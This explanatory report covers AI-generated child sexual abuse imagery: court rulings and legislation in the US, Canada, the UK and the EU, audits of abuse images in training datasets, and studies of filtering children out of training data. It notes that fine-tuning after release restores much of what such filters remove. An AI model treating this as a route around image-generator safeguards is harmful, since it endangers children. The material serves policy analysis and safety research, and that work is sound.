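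This defence of the pictures also may not extend to the model that makes them, because someone who can download the model may be able to fine-tune it on photographs of a classmate. At most, the argument supports access to finished pictures, or to a hosted service that reliably refuses to depict real children.

Legalising synthetic images would free police from pursuing people who make and share them, but the burden on investigators would remain. Analysts could not spot the images by recognising a known victim. More of them would probably circulate, giving officers more files to sort and making the deepfake defence more useful to people who possess real recordings.

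One way to avoid both problems would be to allow only pictures that nobody could mistake for photographs, such as obvious cartoons. Police could then set them aside at a glance. But many people who now seek out real recordings might not settle for cartoons. More realistic pictures might work better as a substitute, but they would also make real victims harder to find.

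## How courts and legislatures have weighed the two claims

UK law bans both realistic AI images of child sexual abuse and obvious cartoons of it, and prosecutors do not have to show that either makes viewers more dangerous. In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2026 that the government could not prosecute a man for keeping obscene, fully synthetic images in his own home. Research on how such images affect viewers was inconclusive in both countries. The results differ mainly because American courts, unlike British law, count that uncertainty against the government.

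### American law before image generators

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, but not obscenity. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if it meets all three of these conditions: the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex; it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way; and it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

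The August 2026 ruling reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) starts from *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). In that case, police had found three reels of obscene film in a man's house, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that a state may regulate the trade in obscene material but may not punish someone merely for having it at home. Georgia had also argued that obscenity could lead to sexual violence, an early version of the amplification claim, and the Court replied that there seemed to be little empirical basis for this. Later rulings kept the right narrow, so it does not cover buying obscene material, importing it or carrying it across state lines.

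*New York v. Ferber* (1982) allowed states to ban CSAM, which American statutes call "child pornography", whether or not it was obscene. The Court's main reasons concerned the child who was filmed. The film is a permanent record of the abuse, its circulation adds to the harm, and sales give people a financial motive to abuse more children. The Court also thought a ban would restrict artists little, because a director who needed such a scene could cast an adult who looked younger or simulate it.

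In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court extended this to possession at home. Ohio had convicted a man for keeping four sexual photographs of adolescents, and he relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* in his defense. The Court answered that Georgia had been trying to control what a man thought, whereas Ohio was trying to protect children by destroying the market for the pictures. For images made by abusing a real child, the Court found it reasonable for Ohio to believe that punishing viewers would reduce demand, and it did not require proof that demand had fallen.

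### What the Supreme Court decided in 2002

In 1996, Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, including computer-generated images that involved no child. An adult-entertainment trade association sued, and the Supreme Court struck down the provision in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

Congress had not limited the ban to obscene images, so the ban could have reached serious films with teenage characters, and the government had to rely on *Ferber* to defend it. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, held that *Ferber* concerned how the material was made, and that making virtual images did not require abusing a child. He added that the Court in *Ferber* had recommended simulation as a lawful alternative, which the government now wanted to ban too.

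The government's other arguments concerned the effects of the images once made. One was that virtual images whet the appetites of paedophiles and encourage them to offend, which is nearly the same as today's amplification claim. The Court rejected this argument without finding the claim false. It held that the government cannot ban speech merely because it tends to encourage crime, and that the government had shown only a remote connection between the images and any abuse. A ban would need "a significantly stronger, more direct connection".

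It is unclear what would count as a direct enough connection. The Court also wrote that the government may not prohibit speech because it makes a crime more likely at some indefinite future time. Read literally, that would exclude almost everything criminologists could find, since studies of viewers measure changes in risk. If a perfect study showed that synthetic imagery tripled its users' yearly risk of a contact offence, from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, that would be excellent evidence of amplification. A judge could still call the connection remote, because 997 of every 1,000 users would commit no contact offence that year.

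A later case suggests that American courts would be hard to satisfy. California banned the sale of violent video games to minors, relying on studies that linked the games to aggression. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), objecting that the studies showed correlation rather than causation. It added that ambiguous proof is not enough because the state bears the risk of uncertainty. Most research on CSAM viewers also shows only correlation.

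The government also argued that virtual and real images belonged to the same market, so ending the trade in real ones required banning both. The Court called this implausible and replied with a displacement argument. It reasoned that if virtual images were indistinguishable from real ones, they would drive the real ones out, because few producers would risk prosecution for abusing children when computer images would do.

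The Court cited no evidence for this prediction, which applies at most to abuse committed for money. It also assumes that virtual images are legal and real ones are not, which gives sellers a strong reason to switch. That incentive is weaker where both are illegal.

Synthetic images have not driven out real ones. Realistic generators have been available for several years, yet of the CSAM images the IWF confirms, it still classes about 99 per cent as ordinary recordings. This evidence isn't a fair test of the Court's prediction, though, because synthetic images are illegal in many countries and old recordings keep circulating whether or not anyone makes new ones. The ruling also did not depend on the prediction being right, because the government had to justify the ban and the Court only had to find its justification inadequate.

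The government also said that offenders could use virtual images to seduce children. The Court replied that they could also use cartoons, video games and sweets, and that Congress could punish adults who give unsuitable material to a child without banning it for everyone. The government further said that prosecutors would struggle to prove that a picture showed a real child. The Court held that the state may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech that resembles it.

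Several justices were less sure about that last point. Justice Thomas agreed with the result partly because the government could not name any defendant who had been acquitted by claiming that his images were computer-generated. He thought the government might have a compelling reason to ban some lawful images as well if technology ever made the laws against real CSAM unenforceable. Justice O'Connor would have allowed a ban on images virtually indistinguishable from photographs of real children.

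### The PROTECT Act and pictures of identifiable children

Congress responded in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from" and let defendants escape conviction for such an image by proving that no real child was used to make it. The Act also created a separate offence of producing, distributing, receiving or possessing an obscene image, including a drawing or cartoon, of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, even if the minor does not exist. Producing or distributing such obscene images carries at least five years in prison.

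Prosecuting under obscenity law avoids the main defect of the 1996 law, but prosecutors must persuade a jury that the particular image is obscene, which makes the trial about community standards rather than children. Persuading a jury is presumably easy when AI-CSAM is realistic and more severe. It is harder for milder images, and a plain nude may not show sexually explicit conduct at all.

The Act also made it illegal to advertise or offer material as real CSAM, even if the seller has only virtual images or no images at all. The Supreme Court upheld this provision in *United States v. Williams* (2008). It applies to someone who passes off synthetic files as recordings, but not to someone who offers them as virtual.

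Federal law treats altered imagery differently, banning sexually explicit images created or modified to show an identifiable minor. Prosecutors need not prove obscenity, and it is no defence that no real child was used. The plaintiffs in 2002 did not challenge this rule, and the Court remarked that such images "implicate the interests of real children".

Federal appeals courts have since upheld the rule in several cases, including *United States v. Hotaling* (2011) and *United States v. Mecham* (2020). The most unusual was a civil case, *Doe v. Boland* (2012). A lawyer working as an expert witness had turned stock photographs of two children into sexual images to show courts how hard it was to tell real pictures from edited ones. The children's families sued, and he had to pay $300,000. He was liable because the pictures made these particular children appear to be in pornography, even though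 nobody had abused them and there was no suggestion that the images would lead anyone to do so.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a federal offence to publish sexual deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent, with higher penalties if the person is a minor. It covers nude images, such as those undressing apps produce, and requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. The offence does not cover someone who makes such an image but does not publish it. Most US states have also passed laws on AI-CSAM. Any that ban fully synthetic images without requiring them to be obscene could be struck down under the 2002 ruling.

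### The Anderegg decision

Prosecutors say Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Wisconsin, used an image generator on his own laptop to make hundreds of realistic images and sent some of them to a minor on Instagram. Meta, which owns Instagram, reported the messages to NCMEC in October 2023. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending them to a child under 16. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed.

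The Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026. The judges found the possession offence unconstitutional on these facts (an "as-applied" ruling) but did not strike it down altogether. The government had conceded that the images showed no actual child and could not be linked to one. The Seventh Circuit covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and courts elsewhere are free to disagree.

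The judges first considered the government's argument that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's laptop had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet. They noted that Stanley's film reels had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that the government planned to prove the charge solely by showing that Anderegg had the images at home. The government then argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material showing adults. The judges disagreed because the 1969 ruling had depended on where the material was, not on what it showed.

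The court then asked whether the government had a strong enough reason to override the right, as Ohio had in *Osborne*. The government offered four reasons: offenders might use the images for grooming, the images might normalise abuse, a ban would shrink the market for real CSAM, and realistic fakes make real cases harder to prove. The Supreme Court had rejected all four in 2002. The government pointed out that the 1996 law had covered images that were not obscene, while this charge required obscenity. This difference did not help the government, because its reasons for overriding the right at home did not depend on whether an image was obscene.

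The government's lawyers did little to support the amplification claim. The 2002 ruling had left room for better evidence, but the judges found that the government had merely repeated its old arguments, and they set passages from its 2001 and 2025 briefs side by side (full text at Law.co). They also looked at some of the research and called the results inconclusive. A 2021 US Sentencing Commission report found that 43.9 per cent of possession offenders had engaged in aggravating conduct before or at the same time as their offence. An earlier commission report concluded that most research did not show that viewing CSAM causes sex offences in the absence of other risk factors.

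These findings are about real CSAM, and the 43.9 per cent figure cannot show which behaviour came first. The judges' review appeared only in a footnote and did not decide the case. They said they had misgivings about applying the 2002 ruling to modern image generators, but that a lower court must follow it.

The production, distribution and transfer charges remain, which considerably limits the ruling's practical effect. A person can get a synthetic image only by making it or receiving it from someone else, and the 2003 Act punishes both. Stanley had not filmed the reels found in his house, but a person who possesses a generated image is often the one who produced it. The right to keep it protects him very little if the state can prosecute him for producing it. The Seventh Circuit did not have to decide whether the right extends to making an image for private use, because the government's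 appeal concerned only possession. Anderegg could raise the question later if a jury convicts him.

The position in the United States is now roughly as follows:

| Material | Making or distributing it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of a real child | Crime | Crime |
| Sexually explicit altered image of an identifiable child | Crime | Crime |
| Fully synthetic and obscene | Crime | Protected in the Seventh Circuit |
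| Fully synthetic and not obscene | Protected | Protected |

### What the concurrence asked for

Judge Lee, who wrote the main opinion, also wrote a separate one that Judge Kolar joined. He asked the Supreme Court for more guidance on virtual CSAM "if an appropriate case should arise". He recalled that Justices O'Connor and Thomas had predicted in 2002 that technology would make fakes indistinguishable from photographs, and suggested that this may have happened. He also cited NCMEC's warning that AI images take up police resources and get in the way of identifying real victims.

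Lee raised an argument the government had not made, that demand for synthetic images could increase demand for real ones if developers or users want real abuse images to train models on. This would bring the case closer to *Osborne*. Researchers have found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators. The argument seems weak for large general-purpose models, since their developers collected pictures from the web in bulk and did not pay anyone for abuse images. It is more plausible for people who fine-tune models on images of known victims. But even they can use existing recordings, so a court would want evidence that their demand leads to new abuse. Lee accepted that the record contained too little evidence to settle such questions.

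The government had 90 days, until 23 November 2026, to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, unless it obtained an extension or asked the appeals court to rehear the case. Calvert (2026) argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the decision shows why the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law. When the paper was published on 10 November, the Seventh Circuit's ruling was still the leading decision on possessing AI-CSAM at home.

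An earlier case had given the justices a chance to review the same statute. Officers searching Eddie Seaton's computer found three anime images, according to the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), and he lost his appeal in October 2025. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), asked the Supreme Court to consider whether the obscenity offence can apply to a hand-drawn cartoon that shows no real or real-looking person. On 27 March, the Solicitor General waived the government's right to respond unless the Court asked for a response (*Waiver*, 2026).

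That was a bad sign for Seaton, because the Court almost never takes a case without first asking the other side to respond. There is no indication that it took this one, and five months later Judge Lee was still waiting for a suitable case. A refusal would not have meant that the justices agreed with the conviction, because they turn down nearly all petitions and usually give no reason. Seaton would also have been an awkward case for deciding what people may keep at home, because the provision he was convicted under covers possession with intent to distribute, and *Stanley* has never protected distribution.

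### Canada accepted a reasoned apprehension of harm

A year before the American ruling, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on a similar dispute in *R. v. Sharpe* (2001). Canadian law banned possession of sexual images of anyone under 18, and the court interpreted the ban to include images of imaginary people. John Robin Sharpe argued that the ban violated his freedom of expression.

The trial judge heard expert evidence on both displacement and amplification. He found that some highly erotic material incites some paedophiles to offend and helps others relieve sexual tension, but that nobody could say which effect was greater. An American court would probably have ruled against the government on that finding alone. The trial judge struck the offence down, but the Supreme Court of Canada restored most of it.

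Chief Justice McLachlin held that Parliament needed only a "reasoned apprehension of harm", meaning a fear with some rational and evidential basis, rather than scientific proof. Disagreement among experts did not defeat Parliament's case, because human behaviour is complicated and courts should not demand more certainty than the subject allows. She accepted that the material could encourage distorted beliefs, fuel fantasies that lead some people to offend, and help offenders to groom children. She also relied on the harm to children abused to make real images, so the case does not show that the court would have upheld a ban covering only depictions of imaginary children.

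The standard still limits governments. Disgust alone would not meet it, and the court made exceptions where it thought the risk was small. One covers written or visual material that a person creates alone and keeps strictly private, presumably with diaries and sketches in mind. It is unclear whether someone who types a request into an image generator has created the result alone, and a photorealistic file is much easier to leak and misuse than a sketch. A later court could reasonably argue that the exception shouldn't cover generated images.

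The reasoning in *Sharpe* is most persuasive if you think wrongly permitting an image does more damage than wrongly banning one, because the first leads to child abuse and the second only deprives some people of material of little value. That comparison is weaker if the imagery displaces abuse, since banning a real substitute would also lead to abuse. McLachlin's standard lets a legislature act under that uncertainty, but does not establish which mistake is more likely.

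### British and European bans

British prosecutors do not have to show that an image affects viewers, or even that there is reason to fear it might. The Protection of Children Act 1978 banned indecent photographs of children, and in 1994 Parliament extended it to "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs. The law therefore applies whether or not the child exists. The maximum sentence is ten years for making or distributing these images and five for possessing them. Courts treat downloading a file as making it, so the more serious offence covers many people who would call themselves viewers.

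In 2009, Parliament banned possession of non-photographic "prohibited images" of children, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. To be prohibited, an image must be pornographic and grossly offensive as well as sexual. In its 2007 consultation on the offence, the Home Office said it knew of no specific research into whether viewing such images was linked to offences against children. It relied on the view of police and child-welfare groups that the images reinforce abusers' feelings towards children.

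The UK has to respect freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights, but the Convention allows restrictions to protect morals and prevent crime. Judges applying it also give governments more latitude on moral questions than American courts do. Courts would therefore probably uphold the British ban even if there were good evidence of displacement. Such evidence could persuade Parliament to change the law, though no major party currently seems to want that.

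EU law is more permissive on one narrow point. A 2011 directive, which sets minimum criminal laws for member states, treats realistic images of a non-existent child as child pornography. But it lets each country decide whether to punish someone who makes such an image purely for private use, provided that no real abuse material was used to make it and there is no risk of it spreading. This exception comes close to describing a fully synthetic image from a model trained on no abuse images. In practice the conditions are hard to check because most users don't know what was in a model's training data.

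The European Commission proposed a recast of the directive in February 2024, partly to make sure it covers AI-generated material and deepfakes. The member states agreed their position that December, and the European Parliament adopted its own in June 2025 by 599 votes to 2. Their negotiations continued into 2026. A directive takes effect through national laws, so courts could apply any new offence only after governments had added it to their criminal codes.

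### Offences aimed at image generators

Laws against images apply only once somebody has made or tried to make one. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced by the government in February 2025, would also criminalise making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "child sexual abuse image-generator", with up to five years in prison. It would extend an existing ban on "paedophile manuals" to cover instructions for making AI-CSAM. At the start of 2026 the bill was still before the House of Lords, and the new offence can apply only to conduct after it comes into force.

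The bill defines a generator as something made or adapted for creating abuse images. A custom model trained to reproduce a known victim clearly fits. A general-purpose model that can produce abuse images if its safeguards fail mostly does not, because its developer made it for something else. This definition excludes ordinary artists and software companies, but the developer of a poorly protected general model would also rarely commit the offence. Some cases may be harder to classify, such as an add-on built for adult pornography that other people use for CSAM.

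Justifying the offence requires less criminological evidence than justifying a ban on images. Someone who supplies a model trained on recordings of a survivor's abuse helps others make new images of her, whatever those people do next. For a model that can produce only fully synthetic imagery, the justification depends on why the imagery itself is illegal. The bill also lets ministers permit authorised safety testing, which would otherwise risk breaking the law.

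The European Parliament's version of the recast directive would similarly criminalise AI systems designed or adapted primarily for child sexual abuse offences. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead regulates AI systems largely as products. Its original list of banned practices did not mention sexual imagery. In March 2026, both the Parliament and the member states backed adding a ban on AI systems that generate CSAM or sexual images of people without their consent. The Parliament's version of the ban would exempt systems with effective safety measures. Breaches of the AI Act's bans carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company could face a penalty even if no individual had committed a crime.

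The Parliament's exception would make the strength of a company's safeguards a legal question. The British offence mostly avoids this question because liability depends on what the tool is for. Under the exception, a regulator would need to decide how often a system may fail before its protection stops being effective, which research on viewers would not answer.

### Which arguments need evidence about viewers

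The case for banning altered imagery doesn't depend on how it affects viewers, because in *Boland* the harm was complete once the children appeared in the pictures. Obscenity law doesn't depend on this either, since jurors apply community standards and do not estimate anyone's risk. But obscenity law is poorly suited to the dispute over whether synthetic imagery makes viewers more or less dangerous. A state can use it to ban a synthetic image that harms nobody, but after *Anderegg* can't use it to punish private possession of an image that might make its owner more dangerous.

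The appetite argument depends entirely on such evidence, and how much of it courts require varies greatly between countries. In Canada, the existing studies are probably enough to support a reasoned apprehension of harm, since they show that CSAM use and contact offending often go together. In the United States they are not nearly enough, because researchers would have to show that synthetic imagery causes contact offences. Even then, a court could object that the link was too remote or that a narrower law would do.

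The market argument needs evidence about sellers and buyers rather than how viewing affects people, and financial investigators may be better placed than psychologists to find it.

The question of grooming needs less research than it seems to, because the law can punish grooming directly. Anderegg still faces a charge of sending obscene images to a child, and his right to keep them at home is no defence to that charge. To justify a ban on possession as well, a government would have to show that such charges come too late or miss too many offenders.

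The policing argument is probably the most promising for an American government that wants to ban possession. It does not depend on whether synthetic imagery displaces or amplifies abuse, and Thomas's opinion describes roughly what evidence would support it. Prosecutors could count the defendants who escaped conviction by claiming that their images were artificial, and police could record the hours they spent looking for children who turned out not to exist. Nobody seems to have published either figure. Even good figures might not be enough, since the majority in 2002 rejected the argument on principle and only the Supreme Court can overturn that ruling.

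Current American rules also conflict with the most cautious proposal for using synthetic imagery to reduce abuse, Moen and Sterri's suggestion of giving access to people who register with a psychiatrist. Under *Anderegg*, a man in Wisconsin may keep obscene synthetic images at home without supervision, but staff at a clinic that supplied them to him could face at least five years in prison unless they persuaded a jury that the images had serious scientific value. In the UK, both the clinic and the patient would break the law.

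## Removing abuse images and images of children from training data

Bans on AI-CSAM apply to people who make, share or keep it. Developers can act earlier by controlling which pictures an image generator learns from. They can remove known CSAM, all sexual content, or every picture of a child. The last two are forms of concept filtering, which removes every training image of a chosen kind so that the model does not learn to depict it.

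Developers find known CSAM by hash matching, which compares each file's fingerprint with those of files that a hotline has confirmed as illegal. NCMEC shares 12.1 million fingerprints with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and its analysts check each file at least three times before adding it to the list. Exact fingerprints match only identical copies, while perceptual fingerprints also match slightly different copies but produce some false alarms. Neither kind can detect abuse images that no hotline has seen.

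Removing known CSAM from training data is worth doing regardless of how it affects the finished model, because a developer who leaves it in is storing and copying recordings of real crimes.

But removing CSAM from training data is not enough, because a model may be able to combine the concepts of a child and of sexual activity without having seen any CSAM. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, demonstrated this ability to combine concepts with harmless portraits. They trained image models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in glasses, but none of blonde people in glasses. Given enough training pictures, the models could produce that combination.

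Thorn and All Tech Is Human's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) calls on developers to remove CSAM from training data and to address the risk of training on images of children alongside adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow these recommendations. Developers who use filtering to prevent this combination have to remove at least one of the two kinds of content, and each is far more common on the web than CSAM.

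### The LAION-5B audit

LAION, a non-profit research group, published LAION-5B, an index of about 5.8 billion pictures on the web. The index holds links and captions rather than the pictures, so anyone training a model on it has to download the pictures first. Developers trained some popular image generators on parts of it.

LAION had tried to filter out illegal material with its own classifier and a list of keywords. Some users suspected that CSAM had slipped through, but nobody had measured how much, partly because almost nobody can legally search for it. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found a way to search without viewing the pictures. His team at Stanford University sent links to an outside service, which fetched each picture and compared its digital fingerprint with those on lists of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre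 for Child Protection, which can legally view such material, then verified matches. The team also used a classifier to look for abuse images that were not on any list.

The audit found more than 3,200 suspected images, according to PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*. Outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, or about one in every 5.8 million entries. The models had probably trained on more, because about 30 per cent of the links the team checked no longer worked. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that his gut feeling was that the true number could be two to five times what the team had found.

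LAION withdrew the dataset just before the report came out. Deleting only the few thousand suspect links would have left a public record of them that worked as a directory of CSAM. LAION (2024) reissued the dataset in August 2024 after comparing it with 16.2 million fingerprints from the IWF and the Canadian centre, and with a much shorter list from Thiel. It removed the 2,236 matching links along with about 65 million other entries, so that the changes would not reveal which links were illegal. A stricter version leaves out 176 million entries, about 3 per cent of the original, to remove most sexual content.

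LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound on the links to CSAM known to its partners, since many of the links were probably dead. The matching could find only identical copies of files already on a list, so LAION goes too far in saying the figure refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands. At least 1,089 of the 2,236 links, nearly half, matched Thiel's list but none of the 16.2 million hotline fingerprints. Some of these may have been false alarms, since outside experts had not confirmed everything Thiel suspected. But a short list from one audit roughly doubled the number of matches, so further audits might well find more.

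The clean-up also did not change models already trained on the old version, and Thiel thought most of the harm came from those models. He pointed out that the audit had been possible only because LAION published its data. Most companies keep theirs private, so the audit's findings about LAION are no evidence that their datasets were cleaner.

### What companies have found since

Large developers now say they scan their training data. Google and OpenAI found possible CSAM this way and reported it to NCMEC, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Meta and Anthropic said they scan too. Anthropic said it had not reported any such material from its training data, and Meta did not say whether it had found any. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) lists the filtering of several training datasets among the year's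 achievements, based on what the companies told it. Thorn, a non-profit that supplies detection software, also warns that general filters for adult content can miss CSAM.

Amazon has published the most detail. In 2025 it scanned billions of files from the public web, flagged 1,098,047 as possible CSAM, removed all of them before training and reported them to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376 of them as CSAM, so the scan produced about 250 false alarms for every confirmed file.

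Despite its many false alarms, the filter was probably a sensible one for cleaning data. Amazon deliberately set a loose threshold to avoid missing anything. Even if "billions" means only two billion, the scan wrongly flagged about one harmless file in 1,800, and losing so few hardly affects a model. There were so many false alarms for each real find because CSAM was so rare in the data.

The same threshold was a bad choice for reporting. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC told the Senate that none of the 1.1 million reports was actionable. The reports gave no location and no suspect. In January 2026 Amazon said it lacked the data for an actionable report because of how it had sourced the files. By April, Amazon (2026) had told Senator Grassley that it had identified web addresses for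 the confirmed files, where available, and passed them on, so at least some of the missing information was recoverable. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* adds that staff now review each detection before Amazon reports it, and that the reports include the source address.

These reports also gave the public a false picture of how much AI-CSAM there was. NCMEC's form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick for different things, including an old photograph of real abuse found in training data. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* notes that NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the box ticked in the first half of 2025, and that press coverage described a flood of AI-made abuse images. But 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, which says that none of them involved AI-generated material.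 At least 78 per cent of the reports were therefore not about AI-made abuse images.

Kale and colleagues repeated the mistake in July 2026, after it had been corrected, giving more than 440,000 as the number of reports of AI-generated material in that half-year.

Excluding Amazon, NCMEC counts just over 12,000 company reports of CSAM in training data in 2025, about 3 per cent of the roughly 400,000 American reports that remain. That number is hard to reconcile with a NCMEC official's statement to Bloomberg in January that the other companies had together made only "a handful". Whichever count is right, these reports are evidence that large collections of web pictures contain CSAM.

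### How well software finds pictures of children

Hash lists match only known images, so they cannot be used to remove every picture of a child. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tests more than 20 automated ways to filter out pictures of children. Some estimated age from faces or bodies, some asked a model that can interpret images about the picture, and some searched the caption for words such as "toddler". The paper defines a child as anyone under 18 and includes paintings and pictures that show only part of a body.

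The researchers tested the detectors mainly on 10,000 pictures of people labelled by human annotators. They excluded 63 on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 1,675 that showed a child and 8,262 that did not. The table shows the detector that detected the most children in each group.

| What the detector used | Pictures of children caught | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
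| Picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Picture and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% |

The best detector caught about 1,573 of the 1,675 pictures of children and missed 102. It also flagged about 2,890 pictures without children, so nearly two-thirds of its flags were wrong. On a second set of 2,000 pictures, the best method caught 92.4 per cent and wrongly flagged 13.3 per cent.

In the smaller of the two datasets that the study used for training, 7 per cent of pictures show a child. If the share were the same in a dataset of two billion pictures, this detector, with its miss rate of 6 per cent, would leave about 8.5 million pictures of children behind.

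Creţu and colleagues also object to the computing required. They calculate that checking a dataset of that size one picture at a time would take at least ten years. In practice, though, developers would check many pictures at once. The team itself checked 34 million in nine days on eight high-end processors. At that rate, two billion would take roughly 100,000 processor-hours, which is at least the figure the study gives for training one well-known generator. That could rule the method out for a university or a small company, but a large developer could afford it.

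### How many attempts a filter adds

The researchers then trained two pairs of image models, each pair differing only in whether the training data had been filtered. One pair was trained on a dataset of 2.3 million pictures and the other on 34 million pictures with faces. After filtering, the smaller dataset still contained an estimated 9,800 pictures of children, and the larger one about 519,000.

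Testing whether these models could produce CSAM would have been a crime, so Creţu and colleagues tested whether they could produce images of children wearing glasses, with the glasses standing in for sexual content. Like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and how old they look. Paid raters judged each generated picture, and an attempt counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident that it showed a child in glasses.

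The study measures difficulty by the number of attempts someone would need to be 95 per cent sure of at least one success. Let r be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − r, and the chance that n attempts in a row all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. The measure is therefore the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

If one attempt in five succeeds (r = 0.2), the chance of at least one success is 94.5 per cent after 13 attempts and 95.6 per cent after 14, so reaching 95 per cent takes n = 14 attempts. If one in a hundred succeeds (r = 0.01), it takes 299. For small r, n is close to 3/r, so a filter has to make success ten times rarer to make the task ten times longer. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but a real person may learn from failures and need fewer attempts.

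Ordinary requests needed 12 attempts with the filtered model trained on the smaller dataset and 9 with the other, far fewer than 299. Those figures imply that each attempt had about a 23 per cent chance of success with the first model and 30 per cent with the second. The filter did have an effect, because raters were much less confident that the filtered models' pictures showed a child in glasses. But someone who wants a particular picture and can make one in seconds will not give up after a dozen failures.

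Filtering had a benefit that the number of attempts doesn't capture. The children in the filtered models' pictures looked about 15 on average, compared with between 7 and 8 for the unfiltered models. Because pictures of a 16-year-old and a 6-year-old count equally as successes, the measure probably understates how much harder the filter made it to depict young children. A filter would be worth having even if it mainly protected younger children.

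Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of training data gives limited protection to closed (hosted) models and none to open-weight ones. Fine-tuning after release restored nearly all of what the filter had removed. "None" is fair for anyone willing to modify the model but slightly too strong overall, because someone who downloads a filtered model and never modifies it faces the same obstacle as the user of a closed one.

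Even a perfect filter would not change this conclusion for open-weight models. To simulate one, the researchers tested an existing generator on a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained, so the training data could not have included pictures of it. About 100 requests for the character all failed, but the model could depict it after fine-tuning. The failures are encouraging for closed models, although 100 failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to 3 per cent. It is also easier to keep a new cartoon character out of a model than to keep out the appearance of children, because a 17-year-old looks much like the 18-year-olds who remain in the data.

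### The cost to ordinary pictures

A model that has truly lost the concept of a child cannot draw children for a school textbook or a family's birthday card. Many developers would reject the filter for that reason alone. Creţu and colleagues treat this loss as the filter's purpose and concentrate on what else the model loses.

The filter removed 27 per cent of the pictures in each dataset, and most of the removed pictures did not show a child. But a standard measure of overall image quality barely changed. The researchers found losses only when they asked for subjects that often appear with children. The filtered model trained on faces was worse at producing a playground, presumably because most playground pictures with a face in them show a child's face. The other filtered model was unaffected, probably because more than half of the pictures in its dataset contain no people and enough playgrounds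 remained. Both filtered models made mothers look older, and the one trained on faces also made women look more like paintings than photographs.

A more precise detector did not solve the problem. It wrongly flagged fewer pictures but caught slightly fewer children, and it fixed some of these faults in the model trained on faces. But the model trained on the smaller dataset became worse at depicting playgrounds, which the cruder filter had not affected. The researchers tested only three subjects with 50 pictures each, so they cannot say how far such side effects extend. Those they found seem modest compared with the models' reduced ability to depict children.

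### Whether larger models would behave differently

Commercial generators are trained on billions of pictures, while the study's largest dataset had 34 million. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work even less well at full scale, because the same detector would miss more images of children and a more capable model would combine concepts better. They point to the drop from 12 attempts to 9 with the larger dataset.

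That comparison doesn't really show the effect of scale, because the datasets also differed in other ways. The filter missed a larger share of the pictures of children in the larger dataset, where it caught only 87.3 per cent. Such pictures made up about 2 per cent of what remained there, compared with 0.6 per cent in the smaller one. The larger dataset also consisted entirely of pictures with faces, which suits a test involving glasses. Any of these differences could explain the three attempts.

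A much better detector might change the result. Kale and colleagues list as an open problem whether removing, say, 99.9 per cent of a kind of image would be enough. In the example of two billion pictures, that would leave about 140,000 pictures of children, 14 times as many as remained in the study's smaller dataset but a far smaller share, less than 0.01 per cent. Nobody yet knows whether a model's ability depends more on the number of such pictures or on their share. Earlier research suggests that a model needs some minimum number of examples before it can combine a concept with others, so its ability could drop sharply once a filter leaves fewer than that.

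Filtering has worked against direct requests before. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier image model whose developers removed every picture of a person from its training data and then could not get it to produce any people. But few customers would want a general-purpose image generator that cannot produce people.

The stand-in, a child wearing glasses, is a more serious limitation. Glasses are a small object on a face, and adults and children wear them similarly. Sexual content involves the whole body and differs far more from the ordinary pictures in which children appear. The real combination might therefore be harder for a model to produce, in which case the study understates the protection. The researchers acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than a child in glasses and that a model's abilities may differ between the two. The portraits used by Kale and colleagues have the same weakness,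 because hair colour and glasses are also easy to combine. Both studies are good evidence that models combine concepts in general, but the figure of 12 attempts is not an estimate for CSAM.

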